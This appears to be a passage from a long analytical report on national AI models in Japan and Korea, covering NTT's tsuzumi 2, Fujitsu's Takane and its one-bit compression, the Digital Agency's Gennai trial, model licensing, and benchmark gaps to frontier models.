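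Physical AI is still a better choice for Japan than a late imitation of ChatGPT, because Japanese companies have factory data that foreign labs can't easily collect. It is doubtful whether they need a new general model to use it. A cheaper test of the data's value is already under way. The Cabinet Secretariat's *AIロボティクス戦略に基づく主要政策パッケージ* provides for a separate robot model from the AI Robot Association, a state-supported industry group, with an open-source trial version due around June 2027. GENIAC is also paying for robot data and robot models. METI will learn from these projects, before Noetra's 27,500 GPUs are running, whether Japanese factory data makes smaller models clearly better than Nvidia's. If it doesn't, the additional computing power is unlikely to make up for it.

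## Small models for a customer's own machines, from NTT and Fujitsu

NTT designed its model tsuzumi 2 to run on a single GPU, while Noetra plans to fill a data centre with about 27,500. The model's customers are banks, hospitals and local governments that want AI to read their documents but will not send them to another company's servers. They run it on-premises, on machines they own, or in a private cloud closed to everyone else. Fujitsu sells a model called Takane to the same kind of customer.

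A bank that wants figures copied from loan applications into a database cares about what the machine costs, how reliably the model reads the bank's own forms, and whether any data leaves the building. It has little need for a model that can solve olympiad problems.

### Why size decides where a model can run

木下 (2025), in *NTT版LLM tsuzumi 2 進化のポイント*, calculates the memory for a model's weights like this:

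gigabytes = billions of parameters × bits per parameter / 8

Developers usually store each parameter in 16 bits. Quantization means rounding the parameters so that each takes fewer bits, which saves memory but makes the model less accurate. For a model with 30 billion parameters:

| Bits per parameter | Values a parameter can take | Memory | Hardware that could hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 65,536 | 60 GB | One 80 GB data-centre GPU, such as Nvidia's H100 |
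| 8 | 256 | 30 GB | One older 40 GB GPU, such as the A100 |
| 4 | 16 | 15 GB | A good gaming graphics card |
| 1 | 2 | 3.75 GB | A laptop or an expensive phone |

The chip also needs memory for the model's record of the text it is processing, which grows with the length of the documents and the number of simultaneous users. A 40-gigabyte card that holds 30 gigabytes of weights has 10 gigabytes left for this record.

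Kinoshita, who heads research planning at NTT, uses the 8-bit row to compare costs. The single A100 needed for NTT's model costs about 5 million yen ($32,000), against 50 million yen for the GPUs to run a 400-billion-parameter model and 100 million for a 700-billion-parameter one. But the same slide lists 8 and 16 H100s for the larger models at 10 million yen each, or 80 and 160 million yen in total. The lower figures seem to include only enough chips to hold the weights, so NTT may have understated its advantage.

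The advantage is much smaller against mid-sized models. OpenAI's open-weight GPT-oss 120B has four times as many parameters as tsuzumi 2, but at 4 bits per parameter it takes up about 60 gigabytes and fits on one H100, which costs twice as much as NTT's card.

### A small model with a long training run

NTT planned to start selling the first tsuzumi, named after a small Japanese drum, in March 2024, according to Asia Business Daily's *Japan NTT to Launch Japanese Language Specialized ChatGPT 'Tsuzumi'*. Nishida (2024), in *tsuzumi*, describes a 7-billion-parameter model that NTT trained from scratch on more than a trillion tokens of Japanese and English. Its successor, tsuzumi 2, went on sale in October 2025 with 28.6 billion parameters. NTT trained it on more than 10 trillion tokens, according to the conference abstract *tsuzumi*.

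If all the parameters are active for every token, training tsuzumi 2 took at least

6 × (28.6 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) ≈ 1.7 × 10^24 FLOP,

about forty times as much as the first version and slightly more than LG used to pre-train K-EXAONE, which has eight times as many parameters. This makes sense for NTT's market. NTT pays for training once, while every customer pays for the hardware to run the model, so it is worth training a small model for a long time.

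NTT designed the tokenizer around Japanese grammar and vocabulary, so it needs fewer tokens for Japanese text. This matters more on a single GPU, where the model leaves little memory for the text.

Training from scratch also helps NTT address customers' legal concerns. NTT (2025) argues that lawsuits over newspaper articles in training data could expose a model's users to liability, and that a developer who starts from another company's weights cannot control what data went into them. NTT says it trained both versions on data that it owns or has the right to use. The data it has the right to use may include more than readers expect, because Japanese copyright law allows a good deal of machine learning on published text without the owner's permission.

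### How tsuzumi 2 compares

NTT tested tsuzumi 2 against three open models of similar size (GPT-oss 20B, Google's Gemma 3 27B and Alibaba's Qwen2.5 32B) on Japanese knowledge, grammatical analysis, instruction-following and safety. 木下 calls the results world-class for the model's size and not far behind those of much larger models, including GPT-5.

NTT's choice of comparison models helped its results. Alibaba had released Qwen3 about half a year earlier, and Naver had already used it as a comparison in June. For knowledge and grammar, NTT also tested the versions of most models from before post-training, although customers would use only the finished ones.

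NTT's laboratories also report that tsuzumi 2 does nearly as well as GPT-5 on most parts of the Japanese MT-bench, a set of open-ended questions whose answers another model grades. Strong models now score so close to the maximum on this 2023 test that it can't show how far apart they are. A trial at NTT's internal help desk is closer to what customers need. The model answered staff questions about a finance system by searching company documents. NTT (2025), which chose the documents and graded the answers, says it matched or beat leading outside models.

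NTT (2026) updated the model in May to read pages as images, so it can handle the tables, charts and flowcharts that text extraction scrambles. NTT's examples include taking figures from credit-screening forms. The updated model still runs on one GPU.

### Adapting the model to a customer

One of the two ways a customer can adapt a model is retrieval, which does not change the model's weights. A search program finds the passages in the customer's files that best match a question and gives them to the model along with the question. When a regulation changes, the customer only has to replace the file that contains it.

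Fine-tuning trains the model further on examples of the customer's work. Training all 28.6 billion parameters would be expensive, so developers often train an adapter, a small set of extra weights, and leave the original ones fixed. NTT offered adapters with the first tsuzumi. In the usual kind, a table of weights W becomes

W + B × A,

where B and A are long, thin tables. If W has 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, it contains 25 million parameters. With B at 5,000 by 16 and A at 16 by 5,000, the adapter has 160,000, or 0.6 percent as many. A company could keep one copy of the model in memory and switch between adapters for its legal and accounting departments.

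木下 tested fine-tuning on a Japanese financial planning exam, where the pass mark is 60 percent:

| Training examples | tsuzumi 2 | Gemma 2 27B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54% | 39% |
| 200 | 70% | 44% |
| 500 | 70% | 55% |
| 1,900 | 77% | 64% |

NTT concludes that tsuzumi 2 needs less training data than Gemma 2, and it passed after 200 examples while Gemma 2 needed 1,900. But over the whole range, Gemma 2 gained 25 points and tsuzumi 2 gained 23. Tsuzumi 2 had most of its lead from the start because NTT had already given it extra financial knowledge. A bank would still benefit from that head start, but Gemma 2 was already an old model, and NTT used Gemma 3 elsewhere in the same slides.

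NTT's launch announcement mentions numerous inquiries but no sales figures. It names one customer, Tokyo Online University, which keeps student and staff data on its own network. The university wants the model to answer questions about courses and help write exams. NTT was also starting to explore a joint product with a Fujifilm subsidiary.

Much of the visible demand since then has come from public-sector trials. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications lists a project to test tsuzumi 2 in citizen services in Hyogo Prefecture and Nishinomiya City. NTT West began testing a domestic private model for school administration in Ibaraki City in October 2026, according to Cloud Watch's *茨木市とNTT西日本、国産プライベートLLMを活用した小中学校向け校務AIの実証を開始* (2026). These trials show that local governments are curious, but they are weak evidence that anyone will pay full price.

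### Takane and its Canadian base

Fujitsu built Takane on Command R+, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere, instead of training it from scratch. Fujitsu announced a partnership with Cohere, which sells models to businesses, in July 2024, and Takane followed in September. ITPro's *Fujitsu partners with Cohere to develop Japanese language AI services* reports that Fujitsu made a "significant investment" in Cohere and became the only seller of the services they develop together.

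Fujitsu trained the model further on Japanese and fine-tuned it, and Cohere says it contributed training and technical expertise to that work. Fujitsu added software around the model, including a retrieval system that links facts across documents and a tool that checks answers against laws and company rules.

Fujitsu (2024) published scores on JGLUE, a set of five Japanese language tests. Takane averaged 0.92, compared with 0.84 for Command R+ and 0.88 for OpenAI's GPT-4o. Fujitsu and Cohere ran the tests themselves and corrected the answer keys for two of the five, which they considered unreliable. Those two tests account for about two thirds of Takane's gain over Command R+. The corrections may well have been right, but it would have been better if someone without a stake in the result had made them.

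Fujitsu's *Takane* describes one way a hospital might use the model. If a patient's record says that symptoms appeared "the next morning", Takane can work out the date from the day of admission and put the patient's history in order.

Fujitsu (2026) describes a test with a central government agency on public comments about draft laws. Takane sorted about 120,000 characters of past comments into support and opposition and summarised them in about ten minutes. It also identified, in more than 80 percent of cases, the clause a comment referred to, so officials would still have to check every match. Fujitsu says the whole process can take over a month, but a person reading 500 characters a minute could read the same comments in four hours. Much of the month presumably goes on drafting replies and deciding what to change, which Takane did not do in this test.

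### Compressing a model to one bit

Fujitsu (2025) announced in September that it could store Takane with one bit per parameter, cutting the model's memory use by 94 percent and tripling its speed. The memory figure follows from going from 16 bits to one, which saves 15/16, or 93.75 percent. Fujitsu also published compressed versions of Cohere's Command A, which has 111 billion parameters. That model takes up 222 gigabytes at 16 bits, which fits on four H100s with some room to spare, and 14 gigabytes at one bit.

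Keeping the model useful is much harder. Rounding makes each layer's output slightly wrong, the next layer adds its own error to that, and after dozens of layers the result can be nonsense. Older methods compress each layer as though its input were still correct. If W is the layer's weights and X the correct input, they look for rounded weights Ŵ that bring Ŵ × X close to W × X. Fujitsu's method, called quantization error propagation, uses the distorted input X̂ that the layer will receive, and brings Ŵ × X̂ close to W × X.

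A weight of 2.0 with an input of 1.0 should output 2.0. Suppose earlier rounding has reduced the input to 0.8, and the weight can be stored only as 2.0 or 2.5. The older method keeps 2.0 and outputs 1.6, while Fujitsu's method picks 2.5 and outputs 2.0, cancelling the earlier error. With one bit, each weight has only two options, and finding a good combination for billions of weights is a huge search problem. Fujitsu's *Takane Enterprise LLM with Generative AI Reconstruction* describes using an optimisation technique that grew out of the company's work on special-purpose computers for such searches.

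*When Does Compensating Inherited Quantization Error Help?* (2026) reviews the tests that Fujitsu's researchers published. Adding their method to existing ones improved results for 53 of 60 combinations of model, base method and number of bits. The other seven, all at 2 bits, got worse, but those models were useless with or without it. The correction can also be too strong. On a small Llama 2 model at 3 bits, perplexity, a measure of error, fell from 10.9 to 7.9 at half strength but only to 8.2 at full strength. The tests support the idea behind the method, but they do not go down to one bit.

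The evidence for one-bit compression is Fujitsu's own figure that Takane keeps 89 percent of its accuracy. If the original answered 80 questions out of 100 correctly, the compressed model would answer about 71, and its mistakes would rise from 20 to 29. Fujitsu compares this with other compression methods, which do far worse. For a customer with a small GPU, the useful comparison would be between a large model at one bit and a small one at 4 bits, such as tsuzumi 2, which also takes up about 14 gigabytes. Rounding to 4 bits usually reduces accuracy only slightly.

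Fujitsu's other technique, specialised distillation, makes a small model for a single task. It removes parts of a large model and adds new ones, tries out many designs, and trains the best of them on a larger model's answers. Fujitsu reports that one such model, with a hundredth of the larger model's parameters, predicted whether sales negotiations would succeed more accurately than the larger model and ran 11 times as fast. It reports a saving in GPU memory of only 70 percent, though a model a hundred times smaller should save about 99 percent. The parameter and memory figures probably come from different comparisons.

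### Fugaku-LLM

Fujitsu has also helped train a model from scratch. In 2024 it worked with universities, research institutes and other companies on Fugaku-LLM, a model with 13 billion parameters trained on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. *Sovereign Large Language Models* (2025) puts the training data at about 380 billion tokens, roughly 60 percent of them Japanese. The internet company CyberAgent supplied Japanese text, and the startup Kotoba Technologies adapted the training software to Fugaku.

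Fugaku has no GPUs. It runs on processors that Fujitsu designed and a Taiwanese company manufactured, so Fugaku-LLM depended less on foreign technology than any other model by the companies covered here. It was also small, with training compute of 3 × 10^22 FLOP by the usual formula, about a fiftieth of K-EXAONE's pre-training. Fujitsu's engineers helped speed up the training on their chips, but the company started from Cohere's weights for the model it sells to banks.

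### What counts as domestic in Japan

Japan's Digital Agency, which runs the government's shared IT systems, has accepted Takane as a domestic model. According to the agency's *ガバメントAI（源内）で用いる国産の大規模言語モデル（LLM）の選定結果* (2026), a Japanese company or research institute must have developed the model in Japan. It must also declare whether it trained the model from scratch or built on another one, though either is acceptable. One of the seven models the agency selected in March 2026 had Meta's Llama in its name.

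Takane would be ineligible for Korea's contest for a national model, as SK Telecom's A.X 4.0 was, because it contains another developer's weights. Korea's contest pays companies to learn how to train large models, and they learn little of that by further training somebody else's weights. Japan's Digital Agency wants a service for its staff, and the Japanese counterpart to Korea's contest is Noetra. It matters more to a buyer whether Cohere could stop the supply. Cohere could not switch off copies of Takane on customers' machines, but it could withhold the base for the next version. Fujitsu's investment and exclusive rights make a break less likely.

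The agency also says the trial will support Japan's technological independence in AI, which is harder to justify because Takane does much less for that than tsuzumi 2 does. When the digital minister introduced an earlier translation model from Preferred Networks, he praised it for having no foreign base, so the government recognizes the difference. It could keep its broad rule and still publish each model's origin beside its name.

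### The trial inside the government's AI service

The Digital Agency built Gennai, a chat service with more than 40 specialised applications for civil servants. By the end of May 2026 about 100,000 civil servants had access, and the agency is extending it to 180,000. In the spring the chat service ran on Anthropic's Claude models and Amazon's Nova Lite.

The agency invited domestic developers to apply between December 2025 and January 2026. Fifteen applied and seven passed, according to ASCII's *デジタル庁、国産LLM7件を選定 政府AIで8月から試用へ*. The selection included a test of 50 questions that the companies first saw when their models answered them. One question asked for the main points of a 2018 treaty that doesn't exist, to see whether the model would invent them. Another asked which nationality is the laziest. The agency drew different questions at random for each company, which made the test harder to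 prepare for but also made the results harder to compare.

The models also had to run in the government's cloud with enough security for sensitive but not top-secret information. Developers had to explain how they had lawfully obtained their training data and to supply the model free of charge until March 2027. By May the agency had contracts with five of the seven, for tsuzumi 2, Takane 32B, PLaMo 2.0 Prime from Preferred Networks, SoftBank's Sarashina3 mini and NEC's cotomi v3.

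The first three run on SAKURA Cloud, the only Japanese-developed service among the government's approved clouds, according to the Digital Agency's *Government AI GENAI starts trial use of Domestic Foundation Models*. The agency scheduled several rounds of blind tests there from September to November 2026. Civil servants pick the better of two answers without knowing which model wrote each. The tests compare the domestic models with those already in Gennai.

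Blind choices prevent loyalty to a Japanese brand from affecting the result, but they measure preference rather than accuracy. A reader can easily tell which summary is clearer and may not notice that the clearer one misstates the law. Small differences will also mean little, because with 400 votes between two evenly matched models, chance alone can move the result by about five percentage points either way.

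Confidentiality, the main selling point of small models, matters less here than in a bank. The Digital Agency said in September that all processing in Gennai stays on government cloud machines in Japan and that its contracts bar developers from training on civil servants' data. Foreign models already meet those conditions. Domestic models offer some protection if a foreign government cuts off access, but the agency says it will choose models on performance, regardless of origin.

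The NTT group will earn money from Gennai even if its model loses. The Digital Agency lists NTT Data as the contractor developing the platform's software and another NTT company as the developer of a tool that drafts ministers' answers to parliament.

The agency planned to publish the trial's results around January 2027, according to 福澤 (2026), in *18万人の政府職員で国産AIを使って・育てる デジ庁の行政AI「源内」は最終実証フェーズへ*. Before that, in November 2026, it planned to open applications for paid contracts. It would run a new round of tests before choosing, and start buying in the fiscal year that begins in April.

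## What the companies publish and under which licences

A bank that buys tsuzumi 2 gets the weights on its own machine, but only under a contract with NTT. Anyone can download the weights of SK Telecom's A.X K2, change them and sell the result. But SK Telecom has not published everything that went into its model either, so the labels "open" and "closed" are too crude for comparing the seven companies.

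### Six things a developer can publish

- Weights let other people run the model without the developer and train it further.
- Licence terms determine who may legally use the weights, and for what.
- Training code prepares the data and runs the training. Inference code, which developers publish far more often, only runs the finished model.
- Training data, or a good description of it, lets outsiders look for copyrighted text, borrowed text and gaps.
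- A technical report explains the design and the training.
- Evaluation details, such as the number of attempts and the tools the model could use, let others repeat the tests.

LG's and SK Telecom's scores on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, can't be compared because the companies ran it under different conditions. LG's first K-EXAONE scored 31.4. LG allowed it up to 500 tool calls and used further copies of the model to summarise pages and condense the search history, according to the *K-EXAONE Technical Report*. SK Telecom's A.X K2 scored 9.3 and was allowed ten searches.

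Published weights also let outsiders resolve small discrepancies in reported results. LG's report gives the first K-EXAONE's score without reasoning on a test of long conversations as 60.9 in the results table but 65.9 in the discussion. Anyone with the hardware can run the test to find out which is right.

### Open weights and open source

Open source is a stronger claim than open weights. *글로벌 AI 경쟁력 확보를 위한 오픈소스AI 활성화 방안* (권영환, 2026), a study for Korea's state software policy institute, explains that the Open Source Initiative (OSI), which approves software licences as open source, requires that people be free to use, study, change and share an AI system. The OSI's definition requires the weights, the code for training and running the model, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a similar system, but not the data itself.

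None of the seven companies' main models meets that definition. K-EXAONE 2.0 has a standard open-source software licence, Apache 2.0, but the code that LG AI Research links to on the model card is for running the model, not for training it.

The table shows what the companies had published by early December 2026. "Described" means the developer has written about the data without releasing it.

| Model | Weights | Terms of use | Training code | Training data | Technical report | Evaluation details |
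|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SK Telecom, A.X K2 | Yes | Apache 2.0 | No | Described, some public sources named | Yes | Yes |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.0 | Yes | Apache 2.0 | No | Described | Yes | Yes |
| LG, K-EXAONE 2.5 | Apparently not yet | Free API | No | No | Not yet | Few |
| Naver, HyperCLOVA X SEED | Yes | Naver's own licence | No | Described | Yes | Yes |
| Naver, main HyperCLOVA X | No | Paid service | No | Described | Yes | Partly |
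| Samsung, Gauss | No | Samsung's staff and products | No | Short summary | No | No |
| NTT, tsuzumi 2 | No | Commercial contract | No | Described briefly | Short abstract | Partly |
| Fujitsu, Takane | No | Commercial contract | No | Little | No | Partly |
| SoftBank, Sarashina mini | No | Commercial contract | No | Little | No | Little |

SoftBank and Fujitsu have been more open with other models. SB Intuitions published the weights of the ordinary Sarashina2 models under the MIT licence, which allows commercial use, but limited the large mixture-of-experts version to non-commercial use. Fujitsu and its partners published Fugaku-LLM for research and commercial use.

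SK Telecom describes its data in the most detail. The *A.X K2 Technical Report* lists Nvidia's collections of web text and code and the public multilingual collection FineWeb2, and gives the amount of web text used at each stage. English web text made up about 3.9 trillion of the 8.2 trillion tokens, and an outsider could rebuild much of it from public sources. Korean web text made up about 1.2 trillion tokens and came from SK Telecom's own crawl, which an outsider could not rebuild because the company has not released it. SK Telecom also doesn't name all the open models it used to generate synthetic text.

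The report also explains how SK Telecom handled personal information. The company replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders in text it collected itself, but used public datasets unchanged, relying on their publishers to have done the same.

### Naver's limit of 10 million users

Naver publishes its small SEED models and keeps its main HyperCLOVA X for paying customers. It wrote its own licence for the first SEED models in April 2025. Wind River's copy of the licence, *HyperCLOVA X SEED Model License Agreement*, requires anyone who passes the model on to attach Naver's list of prohibited uses, mark any files they have changed and credit the model.

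Naver's licence for its SEED models sets additional terms for companies with more than 10 million monthly users. Meta put a similar condition on its Llama models, with a threshold of 700 million monthly users. Naver's threshold is about a fifth of Korea's population, so few Korean companies reach it, and those that do, such as Kakao, compete with Naver. A startup can build a product on SEED, but a company of Kakao's size that bought the startup might have to negotiate with Naver.

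### How LG's licence changed

LG published the weights of EXAONE 3.0 in 2024. The Asia Business Daily's headline was *LG Unveils Korea's First Open Source AI 'ExaOne 3.0'*, but Maginative's *LG Releases EXAONE 3.0* noted that any use other than non-commercial research required LG's permission.

LG released EXAONE 4.0 in July 2025 under similar terms, but allowed educational use as well as research. ScanCode LicenseDB's *EXAONE AI Model License Agreement 1.2* has the full text. Under clause 3.1, users were "expressly prohibited from using the Model, Derivatives, or Output for any commercial purposes", where "Output" means whatever the model writes. LG claimed no rights in the output, but a shop that used EXAONE to draft an advertisement would still have broken the licence. The licence also banned using the model to develop a competing one.

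The European Open Source AI Index's *EXAONE* (2026) checked a minor update of that model part by part. It found published weights, a technical report and a description of the hardware, but no training data. LG's code repository did not contain the training code. The index also noted that the OSI had not approved the licence.

The first K-EXAONE, LG's contest entry in January 2026, came with a new licence that allowed commercial use. But clause 2.2 required a separate agreement with LG for distributing or sublicensing the model commercially, and for "making the Model and Derivative Work available to third parties" as a business. A bank could use K-EXAONE to summarise its own files, but a startup selling a chatbot built on the model would, on a plain reading, have needed LG's permission. It was less clear whether a bank could use the model to answer customers' questions on a help page.

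LG dropped these conditions when it released K-EXAONE 2.0 under Apache 2.0 on 31 July. The change affected users differently:

| User | EXAONE 4.0 | First K-EXAONE | K-EXAONE 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university that publishes research on the model | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A bank that summarises its own documents | No | Yes | Yes |
| A startup that sells a chatbot built on the model | No | With LG's agreement | Yes |
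| A cloud company that charges for access | No | With LG's agreement | Yes |
| A rival that trains its own model on the output | No | Yes | Yes |

LG AI Research describes the new terms, Apache 2.0, as "allowing commercial use without restrictions". That is nearly right, since the licence mainly requires anyone redistributing the model to include the licence, keep existing notices and mark changed files. LG still tells users on the model card not to use the model maliciously or against its ethical principles. Apache 2.0 has no such condition, so LG probably could not enforce this through the licence. LG also cannot withdraw copies that people have already downloaded, which has consequences for safety.

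LG was catching up with its competitors on licensing. SK Telecom had released its older A.X 3.1 and 4.0 under Apache 2.0, according to its *A.X LLM Series*, and it used the same licence for A.X K1. Seok reported that people on social media cited the licence as an advantage and that A.X K1 had more than 8,800 downloads in four days. LG still won the January evaluation with the stricter licence, so the ministry can't have given the terms much weight at that stage.

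The change did not extend to everything LG publishes. Digital Today reported that LG had released EXAONE 4.5 in April for research, academic and educational use. That model has roughly 33 billion parameters and can run on one or two data-centre GPUs, whereas LG's instructions for K-EXAONE 2.0 call for sixteen. LG has therefore given its freest terms to the model that the fewest companies can afford to run. SK Telecom is similarly selective. Its *A.X K2 ALM* (2026) puts the speech version of the company's model under a research licence.

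### K-EXAONE 2.5 and the missing weights

LG announced K-EXAONE 2.5 on 9 November as an API. Neither The Korea Times nor 황 (2026), in *LG AI연구원, 'K-엑사원 2.5' 무료 개방⋯8주 만에 성능 70% 향상*, mentions a download, and LG does not seem to have released the weights since.

Researchers can test 2.5 through the API, but they can't examine its weights or train it further. Developers who build on it depend on LG in a way that users of 2.0 do not, because LG can start charging, change the model or switch it off.

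LG may have a harmless reason for not publishing 2.5. It made the model to try out training methods for its third-round contest entry, which it plans to finish in January, and may see little point in publishing a model it will replace within three months. The licence and weights of the January model will be better evidence of whether LG is becoming less open as its models improve.

### Why Korean companies publish and Japanese ones sell

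According to Asia Business Daily, the ministry gave the five original contest teams credit for promising commercial licences because it expected the licences to lead to more AI services and better public access to AI.

권영환 concludes that Korean developers publish models mainly to prove their technical ability, because they are little known abroad and have little influence over other developers. LG and SK Telecom can also release large language models for free without giving away their main products, since LG sells industrial models for factories and SK Telecom sells subscriptions and computing.

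NTT and Fujitsu come much closer to selling the model itself. If NTT published tsuzumi 2 under Apache 2.0, any IT company in Japan could install it for a bank and charge for the work. Fujitsu would presumably need Cohere's consent to publish Takane, because it contains Cohere's weights. Japanese government buyers have not pushed either company to publish. The Digital Agency asked for models it could run in its cloud, free of charge during the trial, but did not require developers to release the weights.

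Keeping their models closed makes Japanese companies' claims less credible. NTT itself compared tsuzumi 2 with Gemma and Qwen, and outsiders can't repeat the comparison without a contract. Fujitsu's claim that Takane keeps 89 percent of its accuracy when compressed to one bit is just as hard to check, though researchers can test the method on the compressed Cohere models that Fujitsu published. A closed model also attracts fewer outside developers who might find its faults or write tools for it.

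Korean companies give up licensing income in the hope that many people will use their models, but adoption has been slow. LG's page for K-EXAONE 2.0 showed 3,334 downloads in a month, which is modest for the country's largest model, although such counts include repeated automated downloads and exclude copies that companies share internally.

권영환's survey of 371 Korean AI developers suggests why a good licence isn't enough to get a domestic model adopted. About half worried about depending on a particular platform or company, which should favour an open Korean model. But 51 percent considered both Korean and foreign open-source AI important, so many will probably choose whichever model works best. Most were still exploring the technology or using it for research, and had not put it into products.

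### Should a state-funded model be open?

The argument for open licences is that taxpayers have already paid for the models. Once a model exists, another user costs the developer almost nothing, so a licence that shuts companies out denies them a benefit without saving the state money. If only LG can sell K-EXAONE, the government has subsidised one of the country's richest groups, whereas a licence that let anyone sell it would give a startup in Busan the same model as LG's subsidiaries. Publication also lets outsiders check whether the money produced what the developer claimed.

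The main objection is that foreign competitors also get the model for free. Alibaba can study K-EXAONE 2.0, and an American cloud company can rent it out and keep the income, even though Korea would have paid for the chips.

Foreign competitors currently have little to gain from Korean releases. K-EXAONE 2.0 trails the leading Chinese open models on most of LG's own benchmarks, so Alibaba has no need to copy it. Korean developers also use a lot of openly published foreign work. SK Telecom adopted DeepSeek's method for finding the relevant parts of a long document, and much of its English training text came from Nvidia. If every country stopped sharing its results, Korean teams would lose more than they gained by protecting their own.

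The objection will become more serious if a Korean model reaches the frontier, because a foreign lab could then save a lot of money by taking its weights or copying its methods. A licence would offer limited protection. LG's January terms could have stopped a foreign cloud company from openly renting out the model, but they also restricted Korean startups, which the ministry wanted to help. A limit based on the number of users, like Naver's, would spare the startups. Neither kind of licence would stop a foreign lab from studying the weights in private.

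In the frontier programme, the government will again have to weigh whether to publish the model freely. It plans to take shares in the developers, so free publication would reduce the value of its investment. But if the model stayed closed, Korean companies would have to pay for something the public had helped to fund.

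## How close the models are to the frontier

LG AI Research wants a "frontier-level" model by January 2027, and Korea's science ministry wants models that reach 95 percent of the best performance. A frontier model's general capability is at or near the highest that exists at the time. "Near" can mean at least three things, and Korea's position looks quite different under each.

- Share of the best score: divide the model's score by the top score on the same test. The ministry's target works this way.
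- Lag in months: find the date when a leading developer first reached the score the model has now, and count the months since.
- Rank among open-weight models: leave out every model that nobody can download, and see where the model comes among the rest.

Vice minister Ryu Je-myung could be right that the gap has widened since April even if the Korean teams are no further behind in time. If the leader's score rises by two points a month, a Korean team that is always six months behind trails by 12 points. If the leader speeds up to four points a month, the same lag produces a gap of 24 points.

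LG's EXAONE 4.0 ranked fourth among open-weight models in July 2025, according to The Asia Business Daily's *LG AI Model 'Exaone 4.0' Ranks 11th Globally, 4th Among Open Models*. The much larger K-EXAONE ranked seventh in January 2026. These rankings leave out closed models such as Claude and ChatGPT, and they don't show how many points a model is behind the best one.

### What 95 percent depends on

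In this made-up example, a national model nearly matches the leader on an easy test and does badly on a hard one:

| Tests averaged | Leading model | National model | Share of the best |
|---|---|---|---|
| One easy test | 90 | 88 | 98% |
| One hard test | 40 | 24 | 60% |
| One easy and one hard | 65 | 56 | 86% |
| Nine easy and one hard | 85 | 81.6 | 96% |

In the last row, the national model passes the 95 percent mark without improving at anything. Small gaps between scores near the maximum also mean large differences in reliability. If the leader answers 99 of 100 questions correctly, a model can meet the 95 percent target with about 94 correct answers, which means it makes six times as many mistakes as the leader.

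How close K-EXAONE 2.0 comes to the frontier depends on which tests are counted. LG AI Research lists the model's results on 24 benchmarks beside those of three Chinese open models, of which DeepSeek V4 Pro is the strongest. Across all 24, LG's model averages 73.3, which is 94 percent of DeepSeek's 78.3. Without the two safety tests, on which LG's model is far ahead, the share falls to 90 percent. Among the remaining 22 tests, it is 94 percent on the 12 where DeepSeek scores above 85 and 82 percent on the other ten. On the three coding tests it is 77 percent. DeepSeek V4 Pro was not the best model available, so LG's share of the frontier is lower than these comparisons suggest.

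| Benchmark | K-EXAONE 2.0 | Qwen3.5 | GLM-5.1 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters | 750 billion | 397 billion | 754 billion | 1.6 trillion |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 68.2 | 76.4 | 73.6 | 80.6 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command line) | 43.8 | 51.3 | 61.8 | 64.0 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 18.3 | 28.7 | 31.0 | 37.7 |
| τ3-Banking (customer service) | 14.2 | 13.4 | 11.5 | 25.8 |
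| OpenAI-MRCR (long conversations) | 94.4 | 93.0 | 71.5 | 92.9 |
| KMMLU-Pro (Korean professional exams) | 69.1 | 77.4 | 75.8 | 80.5 |

DeepSeek V4 Pro beats K-EXAONE 2.0 on 21 of the 24 tests. Alibaba's Qwen3.5 beats it on 19 with about half as many parameters. In its announcement, LG AI Research compared K-EXAONE 2.0's banking score of 14.2 with those of GLM-5.1 and Qwen3.5 but left out DeepSeek's, which is nearly twice as high.

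On most of these tests, LG was at least a month behind the Chinese open models, and probably a good deal more. *K-BrowseComp* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), a paper from June, had already tested GLM-5.1 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, and LG did not release K-EXAONE 2.0 until 31 July.

### Scores from an independent tester

Artificial Analysis tests every model itself under the same settings, so developers don't choose the comparisons in its index. In August 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) placed Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 first with 63 points. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3 vs K-EXAONE* lists 60 points for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot. Willison (2026) reported the scores of two other Chinese models, and Money Today's *A "Dokpa-mo" Effect?* (2026) gives the scores of the newest Korean models.

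| Model | Country | Index, August 2026 | Share of the top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | US | 63 | 100% |
| Kimi K3 | China | 60 | 95% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, August version | China | 53 | 84% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | China | 52 | 83% |
| Motif 3 | Korea | 47 | 75% |
| Solar Pro 4 (Upstage) | Korea | 42 | 67% |
| A.X K2 (SK Telecom) | Korea | 35 | 56% |
| K-EXAONE 2.0 (LG) | Korea | 31 | 49% |
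| K-EXAONE, first version | Korea | 22 | 35% |

Moonshot had thus met Korea's target, and no Korean developer was close. Qwen 3.8 27B's score is probably the most awkward for the Korean conglomerates, because the model has 27 billion parameters and scored 21 points higher than K-EXAONE 2.0, which has 750 billion.

The Korean startups also beat the conglomerates. LG's model was 16 points behind Motif's on this index, and Motif's was 16 behind Claude Opus 5. Kan, Wang and Patel (2026) write in *Korea’s Trillion-Dollar Sovereign AI Investment* that, in their experience, a gap of ten points or more has almost always meant a step change in what a model can do. They put Motif's staff at fewer than 30 and the computing cost of Motif 3, including experiments, at about $15 million.

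Scores from different versions of the index are not comparable because Artificial Analysis keeps replacing tests with harder ones. The first K-EXAONE, though unchanged, scored 32 in January, according to The Korea Times (2026), and 22 in August. Artificial Analysis' *K-EXAONE* lists an estimated score of 14 on a later version.

Shares of the top score are a little safer to compare. When the January version came out, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 led with 51 points, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*, so K-EXAONE had 63 percent of the best score. In August, the contest entries of the three teams that the ministry kept had between 49 and 59 percent. Lee reported that Ryu said that month that the gap with the world's top models had narrowed since the first round. On this measure, it narrowed only for Motif, which he was eliminating. The other teams' shares fell partly because Artificial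 Analysis (2026) had shifted the index in June towards agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with software tools.

### Why A.X K2 now scores 9

SK Telecom's A.X K2 scores only 9 points on the current version of the Artificial Analysis index, against a median of 23 for open-weight models with more than 150 billion parameters. Much of its drop from 35 comes from the index's published method, which now combines nine tests and gives agent tasks 60 percent of the weight. In the office test with the most weight, the model gets a folder of spreadsheets, emails and interview transcripts from an invented business project and has up to 500 steps to produce the finished documents. Other tests have the model change real open-source software or do scientific work through a command line.

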